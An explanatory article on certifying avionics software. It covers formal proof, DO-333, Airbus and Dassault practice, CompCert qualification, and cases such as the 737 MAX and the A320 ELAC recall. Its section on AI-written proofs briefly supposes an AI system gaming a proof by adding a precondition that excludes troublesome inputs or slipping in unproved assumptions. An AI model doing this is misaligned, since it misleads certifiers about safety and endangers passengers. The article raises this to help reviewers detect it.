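RTCA and EUROCAE have a joint committee on reused software, called SC-240 at RTCA and WG-117 at EUROCAE. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024), the work grew out of a 2019 inquiry into whether existing standards suited unmanned aircraft. Developers wanted to know how to use service history, commercial off-the-shelf software and open-source software under DO-178C.

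The committee is writing a supplement to DO-178C on off-the-shelf and open-source software. The first edition is to cover only levels C and D, and a second is to add A and B. The committee will cover service history in a separate report, recording where its members agreed and disagreed, and what information they would need to reach agreement.

The work is about two years late. The 2024 schedule had final review ending in June 2024 for the supplement and June 2025 for the service-history report. EUROCAE did not open the draft supplement, ED-337, for comment until February 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-337*, 2025). In June 2026, the FAA (2026) still listed RTCA's version, DO-395, as in progress and planned to recognize it in a new advisory circular. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* lists ED-337 as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2026, and gives June 2027 for the service-history report and the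 second edition. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, which gives the committee's next meeting as 14 December 2026, lists only one published item, a plan for future work dated December 2025.

Extending the supplement to the strictest levels is contentious. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that Steve Horvath of the avionics maker Garmin asked whether off-the-shelf software could achieve high criticality. The FAA and EASA representatives each answered that they needed more information and that experts were reviewing the question.

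Daniels and Tudor object more fundamentally. They see strong industry lobbying to allow software that followed no standard into safety-critical systems based on its service record, and they think the usual statistics make such records look better than they are. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistics, but they set conditions that an off-the-shelf operating system would hardly ever meet, so both sides would reject many of the same claims for software of that size. Cyril Marchand of Thales chairs the subgroup writing the service-history report. Mutuel and colleagues credited him with the approach to software service history in their 2016 study, so that study's proposal of a million hours for level A may come up again.

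## How formal proof of flight code works and what it replaces in certification

Unlike tests and service records, a formal proof needs no failure-free hours, but it establishes only the property someone specified. Six lines of flight-control code are enough to show how a proof works and how a correct proof can miss a dangerous fault.

### Proving a limiter

A limiter stops a control surface from jumping. In each cycle, it moves the surface command toward the value the pilot or autopilot has requested, by at most d, and keeps it within the surface's permitted range, from lo to hi. Let prev be the previous cycle's command and cmd the requested value.

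```
1  step = cmd - prev
2  if step > d   then step = d
3  if step < -d  then step = -d
4  out = prev + step
5  if out > hi   then out = hi
6  if out < lo   then out = lo
```

Suppose the unit is a hundredth of a degree, the range is −2,000 to 2,000 (20 degrees either way) and d is 50. If prev is 300 and cmd is 1,000, the program cuts the step from 700 to 50, and the output is 350.

An engineer might want to prove that out always lies between lo and hi and never differs from prev by more than d. The proof assumes that prev is in range, lo is no greater than hi, and d is not negative.

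The range property follows from the last two lines. After line 5, out is at most hi. Line 6 changes out only if it is below lo, and then sets it to lo, which is also at most hi.

For the step property, lines 2 and 3 keep step between −d and d, so line 4 produces an output within d of prev. Line 5 changes out only if it is above hi. Since prev is not above hi, replacing out with hi brings it closer to prev. Line 6 does the same at the lower end of the range.

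The output of one cycle becomes prev in the next, and the range property guarantees that this output is in range. So if the command is in range when the computer starts, both properties hold in every cycle.

The proof is correct, but the program can still drive the surface the wrong way. Suppose it stores its numbers in 16-bit variables, which hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, and that on this computer a larger result wraps around by 65,536. Let prev be −500 and cmd be 32,767, perhaps because an earlier calculation hit the largest number it could send. The true difference is 33,267, which does not fit, so the program stores

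33,267 − 65,536 = −32,269

Line 3 turns this into −50, and the output is −550. The limiter has moved half a degree in the negative direction, although it received the largest possible positive command. The difference wraps around again in every later cycle. At ten cycles a second, the output reaches −2,000 within three seconds and stays there.

Both properties hold because the output always stays in range and never moves by more than 50. The proof doesn't depend on line 1, so it would still work if line 1 set step to a random number.

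Testing would not necessarily do better. About 1.5 percent of possible pairs of prev and cmd cause the wraparound, so random tests would soon include one. But if the tester checked only the range and the size of the step, the code would pass every test.

The missing property is that out must lie between prev and cmd, or equal one of them. The proof of this fails when, for example, prev is −500 and cmd is 32,767. It succeeds if the engineer assumes that cmd is between lo and hi. The difference is then between −4,000 and 4,000, which fits in 16 bits, so step has the right sign and is no larger than the difference. The easiest way to make sure that cmd really is in range is to add a line at the start of the program that replaces any cmd outside the range with the nearer of lo and hi.

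Even these three properties do not fully specify the program, because one that always returned prev, and so froze the surface, would satisfy all of them. A complete specification requires out to be the value closest to cmd that is in range and within d of prev. This allows exactly one output for each input.

### Deductive program proof

Deductive tools automate this kind of reasoning. The user supplies the code and a contract for each function. The contract has two parts. The precondition is what the function may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition is what must be true of its output. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) traces the idea to the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare in 1969.

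The tool starts from the postcondition and works backward, calculating what must be true before each line. One requirement is that out be at most prev + d after line 4. Line 4 sets out to prev + step, so step must be at most d beforehand. Lines 2 and 3 ensure this for any value of step, so nothing is left to prove at line 1. The direction property leaves the condition that if cmd is at least prev, the stored difference must not be negative. A theorem prover then tries to prove the remaining conditions.

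If the prover fails, the condition may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover. An engineer has to work out which, and then correct the code, correct the contract or help the prover. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, a 2009 account of Airbus's experience, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues write that calculating the conditions is fully automatic, but proving them usually requires some help from the user.

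When one function calls another, the tool uses the called function's contract instead of its code. This lets it verify large programs one function at a time, but people have to write the contracts, which is most of the work.

The result also depends on how the tool models arithmetic. A tool that treated 16-bit variables as unlimited integers would prove the direction property for the faulty limiter. Souyris and colleagues warn that undefined behavior in a program can invalidate proofs of its requirements, so engineers have to rule it out separately.

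### Abstract interpretation

An abstract interpretation tool calculates which values each variable could have. It works from the code and the ranges of its inputs, and needs no contracts. To keep the calculation manageable, it tracks a simplified description that always includes every value the variable can actually take. The simplest such description is an interval.

In the limiter, prev lies in [−2,000, 2,000] and cmd can be any 16-bit number. The difference cmd − prev therefore lies in [−34,768, 34,767], which is too wide for 16 bits, and the tool raises an alarm at line 1. If the user narrows cmd to [−2,000, 2,000], the difference lies in [−4,000, 4,000] and the alarm disappears. When the tool raises no alarm, overflow is impossible for any input in the stated ranges.

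An alarm can be false. Suppose a later line calculates out − prev, which is always between −50 and 50, and stores it in an 8-bit variable that holds −128 to 127. A tool that tracks only intervals records that both numbers lie in [−2,000, 2,000] but not that they are close together, so it calculates a range of [−4,000, 4,000] for the difference and raises an alarm. On a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, engineers could spend months dismissing such alarms.

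More elaborate descriptions can track relations between variables, but they take more computing time. The designers of Astrée, a tool that proves the absence of run-time errors in C programs, addressed this by specializing it for control software that engineers generate automatically from diagrams. Souyris and colleagues report almost no false alarms on such software and successful analyses of programs with 500,000 lines. Astrée treats 16-bit overflow as an error even on computers where the wraparound is well defined, so it would have flagged the limiter.

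Other tools apply the same principle to the finished machine code. aiT uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper bound on how long each task can take, and Stackanalyzer calculates an upper bound on how much stack memory each task can use. Just as Astrée may raise a false alarm, aiT may overestimate the time. None of these tools checks whether a program does what the aircraft needs. A limiter that always moved the surface the wrong way without overflowing would pass all of their checks.

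### Model checking

A model checker takes a model of a design, such as a diagram of the autopilot's modes and the events that switch between them, and a property, such as "the two channels are never both in command". The checker explores every state the model can reach. If the property fails, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of events leading to the failure that engineers can replay. For the limiter, the sequence might be the 30 cycles in which the command moves from −500 to −2,000 while the pilot asks for the opposite.

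The number of states limits the method. A design with 40 on-off variables has up to 2^40 combinations of values, or about a trillion, and three 16-bit numbers have 2^48. The checker may run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. Some checkers avoid this by exploring only a fixed number of cycles, but a 20-cycle search would miss the limiter reaching the end of its range.

Mode logic suits model checking because it has many interacting conditions and little arithmetic. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, formally verified the mode logic of its FCS 5000 flight control system. Model checkers can also find test inputs. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Rolls-Royce used the C Bounded Model Checker to generate test cases for safety-critical avionics software.

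A model checker's result applies to the model. If programmers then write the code by hand, they may introduce mistakes that the model didn't contain.

### Proved compilers

Most of these proofs are about source code, but an aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A compiler bug could therefore introduce a fault into a proved program.

CompCert is a C compiler. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes, and they used software to check the proof. The proof covers every program that CompCert accepts, so users do not have to repeat it. Translation validation is an alternative in which a separate tool checks the compiler's output after each run.

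CompCert preserves the behavior of the source code, including its faults, so it would compile the faulty limiter into machine code that moved the surface the wrong way. CompCert's proof also doesn't cover the whole compiler. The 2023 release notes for version 3.13 list fixes to minor issues in the unverified part that first processes the C code.

### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus has used formal proof for certification credit longer than most companies. Moy (2017) reports in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that Airbus used a deductive tool called Caveat in 2002 to prove detailed requirements on the A380 instead of testing individual functions. Airbus calls this "unit proof" and by 2013 had extended it to parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A350. According to Moy and Ledinot, verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest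 of development, so developers had a strong reason to look for alternatives.

In unit proof, engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts during detailed design, and a programmer then writes each function in C. The tool Caveat identifies which data the function uses, and the engineers compare this with the design. Caveat then tries to prove that the code meets its contract, and an engineer analyzes anything it could not prove.

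Airbus found that this took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Once the contracts exist, engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change. This is a big advantage over counting failure-free hours, which may have to restart from zero with every new version. Airbus has not published its savings. *Software is infrastructure* cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30 to 50 percent, but these are weak evidence about a particular aircraft program.

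Caveat analyzed each function separately, with stand-ins for the functions it called, so unit proof could miss a case where one function was written with a wrong assumption about what another provided. In 2009, Airbus was working on proofs of groups of functions to catch such errors, and Souyris and colleagues wrote that no cost-effective method could yet prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements. Airbus kept its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tested the program against them.

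Airbus had also qualified aiT and Stackanalyzer for certification use by then, but Astrée was still under evaluation for future projects. Airbus did not regard any of the three as a replacement for tests of what the software does.

The French manufacturer Dassault Aviation has applied formal verification to the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Developers draw the control laws as diagrams, and a tool generates C code from them in units averaging about 50,000 lines. The diagrams contain a few hundred assertions, statements that must remain true even when inputs are abnormal. Most are simple, such as a requirement that the number passed to a library function be within a certain range.

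Dassault had decided that testing what happens when an assertion fails was costly and inconclusive, so control engineers justified the assertions by hand, which took about one person-month per release. From 2004, a group at the company experimented with formal verification, and by 2013 it was using Frama-C, a toolkit for analyzing C programs. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of the assertions, and deductive proof dealt with the rest. Setting up the analysis also took about a person-month, including finding a few extra assertions that the tool needed to reach a conclusion. The new method therefore saved no labor on the first release, but it saved about a person-month on each later one.

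These results are modest, and they come from engineers at the companies and from tool developers. Formal proof replaced tests at Airbus, but at Dassault it replaced human analysis that testing had never covered.

### What DO-333 accepts

Airbus started under DO-178B, which mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, so it had to negotiate the use of unit proof with the authorities. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, appeared in December 2011 and gives applicants a standard way to use them. EASA recognizes DO-333 in the same document as DO-178C.

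DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. A model is formal if its notation has an exact mathematical meaning, so source code can qualify. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. A sound analysis may raise false alarms, but it cannot miss a violation of the property it checks. A tool that may overlook some bugs can still be useful to developers, but a clean result from it does not count as proof.

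Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the committee's draft in 2010. Together with Moy's account of the final version, it shows how much of DO-178C's checking a proof can take over:

| What DO-178C requires developers to check | What a proof can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are exact and do not conflict | Check them, if they are in formal notation | Review that the notation matches the intended meaning |
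| Each stage complies with the one before | Prove it, if both are in formal notation | Review requirements that developers added themselves |
| Source code meets the low-level requirements | Prove it for all permitted inputs | Justify the assumptions |
| The executable program meets the low-level requirements, including with abnormal inputs | Carry over the source-code proof | Show that the compiler preserved the proved properties |
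| The executable program meets the high-level requirements | Prove some of them | Test, in most projects |
| The program works on the aircraft's computer | Bound running time and memory use | Test on the hardware |

Proof is particularly good for requirements that contain "always" or "never", which no finite set of tests can fully establish. But developers must first translate a requirement such as "the limiter must never move the surface abruptly" into a formula, and show by review or analysis that the formula is at least as strict as the original sentence. A reviewer who accepted the range and step properties as a translation of "follow the pilot's command smoothly" would have missed the wraparound.

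### What replaces test coverage

Structural coverage measurements such as MC/DC do not apply to a proof, but in testing they help expose missing requirements and code without a purpose. A proof of the existing requirements would not reveal either. DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four other objectives.

- **Each requirement is fully covered.** A proof considers all permitted inputs, so developers mainly have to verify its assumptions, such as that cmd is in range.
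- **The set of requirements is complete.** The requirements must specify an output for every input condition. Range, step size and direction together would fail because they allow a frozen surface.
- **There are no unintended data flows.** The limiter's output should depend only on prev, cmd and the three constants. If the code also used the airspeed, either a requirement is missing or the code is wrong.
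- **There is no extraneous code.** If the repaired limiter first forces cmd into range, out can never leave the range, so lines 5 and 6 never change anything. Developers would have to remove them or justify keeping them.

DO-333 requires developers to look for extraneous code by review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical formal tool would miss some of it, because no program can detect all unreachable code in every program without raising false alarms. If developers cannot show that their requirements are complete, the 2010 draft requires them to go back to measuring structural coverage.

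To meet the completeness objective, Airbus used Caveat to prove that each contract specified some behavior for every possible input, and engineers then confirmed by hand that the contract gave a value for every output. Neither step can reveal that the designers forgot a whole function, and Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect missing requirements in general.

### Getting from source code to machine code

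Testing the executable program also checks the compiler's work, but proving properties of the source code does not. Anyone who wants certification credit for the executable program must therefore show that compilation preserved the proved properties. Airbus does this by analyzing the compiler's output and the effects of the compiler options its engineers choose.

Moy describes another method for SPARK, a programming language with proof tools that AdaCore sells. SPARK can turn contracts into checks that run along with the program. Developers run their integration tests once with these checks switched on, to see whether the compiled code violates any contract. They then run the same tests without the checks and compare the outputs, to confirm that the checks did not change the program's behavior. Moy considers it very likely that a compiler error would show up. But the tests again cover only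 a sample of inputs, so the proof's coverage of all inputs does not fully extend to the machine code. CompCert avoids this problem because its proof covers compilation itself.

### Which tests remain

Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would always be mandatory, and would be the main way to verify the executable program. Developers still have to load the program onto the aircraft's computer and check that it works with the real processor, sensors and data connections. At Airbus, integration tests also cover timing.

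Souyris and colleagues give a less obvious reason to keep testing, which is that tests find hardware defects as well as software defects. Manufacturers often develop a new aircraft's flight-control computer and software together, almost from scratch. Replacing much of the large test campaign on that new hardware with proofs could leave hardware faults undiscovered for longer, even if the proofs were better evidence about the program.

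### Trusting the tools

A proof tool with a bug could report that a false property is true. DO-330, DO-178C's companion document on tools, explains how to qualify such tools. The older DO-178B distinguished between development tools, such as code generators, which could introduce an error into the program, and verification tools, which could only fail to detect one. Proof tools counted as verification tools, which had lighter qualification requirements. To qualify Caveat, for example, developers ran it on representative cases and checked that it gave the expected results.

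Confidence in the proof tool comes from a sample of test cases, which is a weak basis for a claim about all inputs. This weakness is less serious than it looks because a bug in the tool matters only if it hides a fault in the flight software, and a project that also tests the complete program has another chance to find that fault.

For some methods, a better solution is to check the proof with a separate program. Brown and colleagues point out that finding a deductive proof may be hard or even impossible, but that checking a finished one automatically is usually trivial. If the tool writes down every step, the checker can be much simpler than the tool, and only the checker has to be trustworthy. CompCert's proof works this way, and since 2019 users have been able to recheck all of it with a separate program.

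Qualification has remained an obstacle. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* says that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, so the agency commissioned a 2014–2016 study of whether it was feasible. The resulting report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, identified obstacles, proposed ways around them and worked through examples with open-source tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program verifier of that name, lists qualification as the most significant step the tool still needs for certification work. It adds that auditors want structured safety arguments rather than raw verification results, and that turning the results into such arguments takes considerable expert effort.

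### Who has used DO-333

In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show applicants and regulators what a DO-333 submission might look like. The companies applied the supplement to a two-channel flight guidance system, which calculates steering commands for the autopilot. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* contains one study each of theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. The studies show what evidence each method can produce for DO-178C's verification objectives, but they were exercises and not a complete certification.

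In February 2017, Moy wrote that no certification project had publicly acknowledged using DO-333, five years after its adoption. He blamed the lack of a general consensus on how to apply it. Some projects may have used it without saying so, since companies rarely publish their certification plans. Companies were also using proof before DO-333 existed. Airbus had already done unit proofs, and Lockheed Martin began using SPARK on the control software of the C-130J military transport in 1997.

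In 2020, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for DO-178C and its supplements, was still answering questions about the formal methods supplement. A developer had asked why the table for executable code lacked an objective that the tables for requirements and source code had. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* explains that the objective does apply, but is in the next table. In 2025, *Software is infrastructure* still used the person-month saving published in 2013 to illustrate Dassault's practice.

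In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that its compiler had passed qualification for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. It said this was the first time anyone could claim certification credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler on critical avionics software. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus.

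The credit is for the step from source code to machine code. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that source-code proofs can now replace some tests of the machine code, even when the compiler has optimized that code. Developers of the most critical software have often restricted optimization because it makes the machine code harder to trace back to its source.

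This answers Moy's observation, but only narrowly. AbsInt reports that the qualification makes it possible to replace tests with proofs of the source code, but not that the ATR project did so. It also does not describe the computer as a flight-control computer. Airbus engineers had already taken an interest in using CompCert for flight control, and Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues evaluated it for level A flight-control software. Qualification applies to a particular project, so a manufacturer that wants to use CompCert on another aircraft has to make the case again, although it can reuse much of the evidence.

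### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write programs along with machine-checked proofs about them. This could remove much of the labor that has kept formal proof rare, such as writing contracts and helping the prover when it gets stuck. But the public cases of certification credit do not show that an aviation authority has accepted an AI-written proof. Engineers wrote the contracts for Airbus's unit proofs, and the CompCert proof was written long before AI could do such work.

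DO-333 is also older than these systems, so it covers them only through its general rules. Developers must qualify a tool only if they rely on its output without checking it. If a qualified checker verifies every step of a proof, it should not matter whether a person, a conventional prover or an AI system found the proof. An AI system that merely asserted that a program was correct would be much harder to qualify, because the usual methods would require showing that it never overlooks a fault.

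A checker confirms that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is worth proving. If an AI system were asked to prove the limiter safe, it could supply a valid proof of the range and step properties, and the checker would accept it whether or not those properties were enough for safety. The system could also add a precondition that excludes the troublesome inputs, or insert an unproved statement as an assumption. A reviewer can catch these problems by reading the contract and a complete list of the assumptions, which is far less work than reading the proof but still a lot of reading for a large program. As AI gets better at finding proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications.

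DO-178C's rules on independent checking raise a further problem if the same AI model writes both the code and its contract. The model may misinterpret the requirement in the same way both times, and the proof will then show only that the code and contract agree. A second model would not necessarily help, because models trained on similar data may make the same error. The safest arrangement under the present rules is for people to write or carefully review the contracts, and for AI to work only on code and proofs that a qualified checker can reject.

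## What a formal proof leaves uncovered

A proof can pass every check and still establish the wrong property or depend on an assumption that is false in flight. Rushby divides the dangers into mistaken requirements, requirements that engineers formalize wrongly or incompletely, and proof tools that accept false theorems. A formalization is incomplete if, for example, the mathematical model leaves out something about the processor, the sensors or the timing. People outside the field tend to worry most about the tools, which Rushby considers the smallest danger.

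### Requirements that are wrong from the start

Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, yet excludes them from the doubt that an assessor should attach to a proof. The proofs he discusses cover small monitoring and backup programs, whose requirements come straight from the safety analysis of the whole system. An error in that analysis would undermine far more than the program. Excluding such errors divides responsibility fairly among engineers, but passengers are exposed to them either way. Moreover, the requirements for the large programs that fly the aircraft pass through several documents before anyone writes code.

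Formal methods can help with the requirements if engineers write them in mathematical notation. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter, proposes that safety standards mandate checking such requirements for consistency and "relative completeness".

A consistency check looks for requirements that no program could meet together. Suppose one requirement limits the pilot's nose-up command whenever the airspeed is too low, and another guarantees full nose-up command in the last 50 feet before landing. The two conflict on a slow landing. A solver would find that case quickly, but two reviewers working on separate documents might never notice it.

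Requirements are relatively complete if they rule out every danger that can be described in their vocabulary. If "airspeed missing" is a possible value, the requirements must cover it. Checking for relative completeness cannot reveal a danger that cannot be described in that vocabulary. In the chapter's example, requirements about when to shut a stable door cannot exclude poisonous fumes from the lubricant on its hinges.

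The requirements for a flight-control function can also have too small a vocabulary. They may use the single term "angle of attack" for both the true angle and the value the sensor reports. Nobody can then write down the requirement that the aircraft must stay safe when the two differ.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function involved in both 737 MAX crashes, was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

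On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The software did largely what its requirements prescribed. In their 2019 reports, the Indonesian accident investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the mistakes in Boeing's safety assessment instead:

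- Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. A major condition did not require a detailed fault tree, and the ban on single failures did not apply to it, so one sensor was acceptable.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the movement within seconds and counter it with the normal controls.
- Its simulator tests moved the stabilizer without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, so the crews had several alarms to interpret at once.
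- It considered repeated activations no worse than one, because it expected pilots to undo each of them completely.

A hardware failure rate would not have exposed any of this. If a vane fails about once in 100,000 hours, as in the earlier example, a single vane roughly meets the 10^-5 limit for a major condition. The calculation would have been correct, but the severity class was wrong. The rate might also have been too low, because data on worn and broken vanes leave out calibration errors. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated Lion Air's replacement sensor.

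A proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded, because the specification would have required the stabilizer to move when the reading exceeded the threshold, and the code did that. A reading 21 degrees too high was still a value the sensor could send, so it would not have violated any assumption about the input's range.

Engineers could have tried to prove a stronger property, that no single false reading can move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The proof would have failed, and a model checker could have produced something like the accident sequence as a counterexample. But somebody would first have had to think of the property, and Boeing's assessment assumed the pilots would correct the problem.

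The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 changed the requirements so that the system compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event and never overpowers the control column.

### Requirements that engineers formalize badly

Even a sound requirement can be mistranslated into mathematics. The worst error is to introduce contradictory assumptions, because any statement follows from them. In the limiter from the previous section, suppose an engineer mixes up two signs and enters lo as 2,000 and hi as −2,000, and the proof also assumes that cmd is at least lo and at most hi. No number satisfies both conditions, so a prover could establish any claim about the output, including that it is always in range and that it is always 1,000,000.

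Contradictory assumptions are fairly easy to rule out. Engineers need only show that one set of values satisfies all the assumptions, and some tools prevent contradictions by accepting only definitions that cannot introduce them. Rushby therefore assigns no remaining doubt to this possibility.

A specification that is consistent but wrong is harder to detect than an inconsistent one, and Rushby calls it the dominant hazard in formal verification. When researchers mechanically checked specifications written in the mathematical notation Z without such checks, they found flaws in most of them, including some of industrial importance.

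Engineers can find errors in the specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and others that should not. Trying to prove that the limiter never moves the surface away from the pilot's command would have exposed the missing direction property. They can also run some specifications like programs and check the results. Other people found flaws in Rushby's own verifications, but none invalidated the theorem, since a wrong definition matters only if the proof uses it.

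The remaining problem is that errors can enter between steps. Two tools may interpret the same notation differently, or programmers may make a mistake when translating a verified design into C by hand. *The Use of Formal Methods* adds that developers may change the design after it is checked, that the code generator or compiler may be faulty, and that the processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that carry out machine code, may have been altered.

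Compilers that have been proved correct close one of these gaps. For the rest, Rushby recommends generating tests from the most detailed formal specification and running them on the real computer, which also tests the proof's assumptions. If such a test fails at the end of development, the failure calls the whole assurance argument into question, so developers should do more than fix the bug.

### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

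seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification, a further proof that the binary code implements the C code, and a separate analysis of how long the binary code can take. Few programs have more thorough proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they still depend on. The right-hand column below gives likely counterparts in a flight-control computer.

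| Area | What the proof assumes | Counterpart in flight control |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines on ARM processors are correct | Code that reads sensors and switches between tasks |
| Hardware | The processor behaves as the model predicts, within its operating conditions | Heat, vibration, power dips and radiation |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not otherwise affect the kernel | The program might use an outdated sensor value |
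| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state | A computer that restarts in flight |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition that normal memory behavior requires | Any step that depends on human reasoning |
| Direct memory access | Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | Data-bus controllers that write readings straight into memory |

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. The developers know this is false for timing channels.

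The developers consider the list an advantage, since a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific points instead of reading thousands of lines of code. They are right, but some points are harder to check than others. Two engineers can review 340 lines of assembly code. The virtual-memory assumption is harder because the machine-checked proof does not force the developers to list every necessary condition, and they say that users have to trust them on it.

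More verification could remove many of the assumptions. Research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team proved an earlier version of its boot code. Verification could not remove the assumption about hardware, however. The seL4 developers note, for example, that a cosmic ray can change memory at random.

### One flipped bit

Suppose the surface is at 3 degrees (prev = 300 in the limiter) and the pilot wants it to stay there. A particle flips one bit of the stored prev, changing it to 300 + 1,024 = 1,324. The program calculates a difference of −1,024, cuts it to −50 and sends out 1,274. The command jumps from 3 degrees to 12.74 in one cycle, almost 20 times the permitted step, and takes another two seconds to come back.

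The processor executed every line correctly. The output was in range and within 50 of the value in prev, as the proof guarantees, but the proof assumed that prev still held the value the program had stored there.

Engineers call this a single event upset. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defenses. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits but does not protect the processor's registers and internal caches. The main defense is to have several channels do the same calculation and outvote any that is wrong. Software can also protect data. The A380's landing-gear software, which Daniels helped program, kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted, and restored any copy that disagreed with the other two.

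### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, an A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather pitched down. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025), it lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

JetBlue's first report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, included a pitch-fault message for the second of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). Flight data also pointed to that computer. Mechanics replaced it, and the system then passed its test. According to the French accident investigation bureau's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC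 to the other.

Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines that ELAC B hardware running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. Operators had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft may have been affected, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The change took a few hours for most of them, but The Brussels Times' *Airbus* reported that around 1,000 needed new hardware. This is probably because some units do not accept new software while installed, since EASA's directive distinguishes "data loadable" units from others. The FAA estimated labor at $255 per aircraft.

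Investigators have established less than the scale of the recall suggests. They examined the ELACs at the manufacturer, Thales, and sent other parts to their makers. By the time of the NTSB's preliminary report in January 2026, Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It still bans L104 but allows later eligible versions as well as L103+.

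Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a Space.com report that solar radiation was unremarkable that day, which fits poorly with Airbus's phrase "intense solar radiation". A flipped bit is still possible, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* describes a lawsuit in which passengers allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during ELAC switchovers. No court or investigator has confirmed this. The event could also have involved both corrupted data and a switchover.

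The evidence that the software version mattered is fairly strong but indirect. Airbus and the regulators consider the same type of computer safe with L103+ and unsafe with L104, but none of them has published what changed. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion, could not see how new software would make a computer more sensitive to upsets, except by removing code that had protected it. Ladkin also pointed to a FlightGlobal article whose headline described the update as protection against in-flight loss of control, but warned that some of the article's information might be misleading. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function whose output the other channels did not check and that the software itself did not protect well enough.

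If Daniels is right, several kinds of evidence could have caught the problem, but an ordinary proof of the source code could not, because it assumes that memory keeps its contents. Engineers can drop that assumption by including the fault in the model. For the limiter, they could store three copies of prev, take a majority vote in each cycle, and prove that the output stays within d of the true previous command even if a particle corrupts one of the copies. The proof would still not cover a bit flip inside the processor after the vote, which other channels would have to catch.

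Failure-free hours on a test rig would have been weak evidence, because the particle radiation that causes upsets is hundreds of times stronger at cruising altitude than on the ground. Fault injection, in which testers flip bits while the program runs, does not require waiting for natural upsets and could have targeted the data that the new version introduced. A review of the change against existing guidance could also have targeted that data. A companion document to DO-178C lists 17 common protections against upsets, including voting, checksums and triple storage.

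Daniels was surprised that the upset happened so soon after the update's release, and takes this as a sign that flipped bits are common and that most avionics tolerate them without anyone noticing.

### Tools that accept a false theorem

Theorem provers are often more complicated than the programs they verify. To limit the risk from errors in the prover, developers can have a separate program recheck the proof, and they can build the prover around a small kernel that performs every basic step of logic. The HOL Light prover's kernel is about 400 lines long. A strengthened version of HOL Light has proved the kernel sound, which the unmodified prover could not do because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

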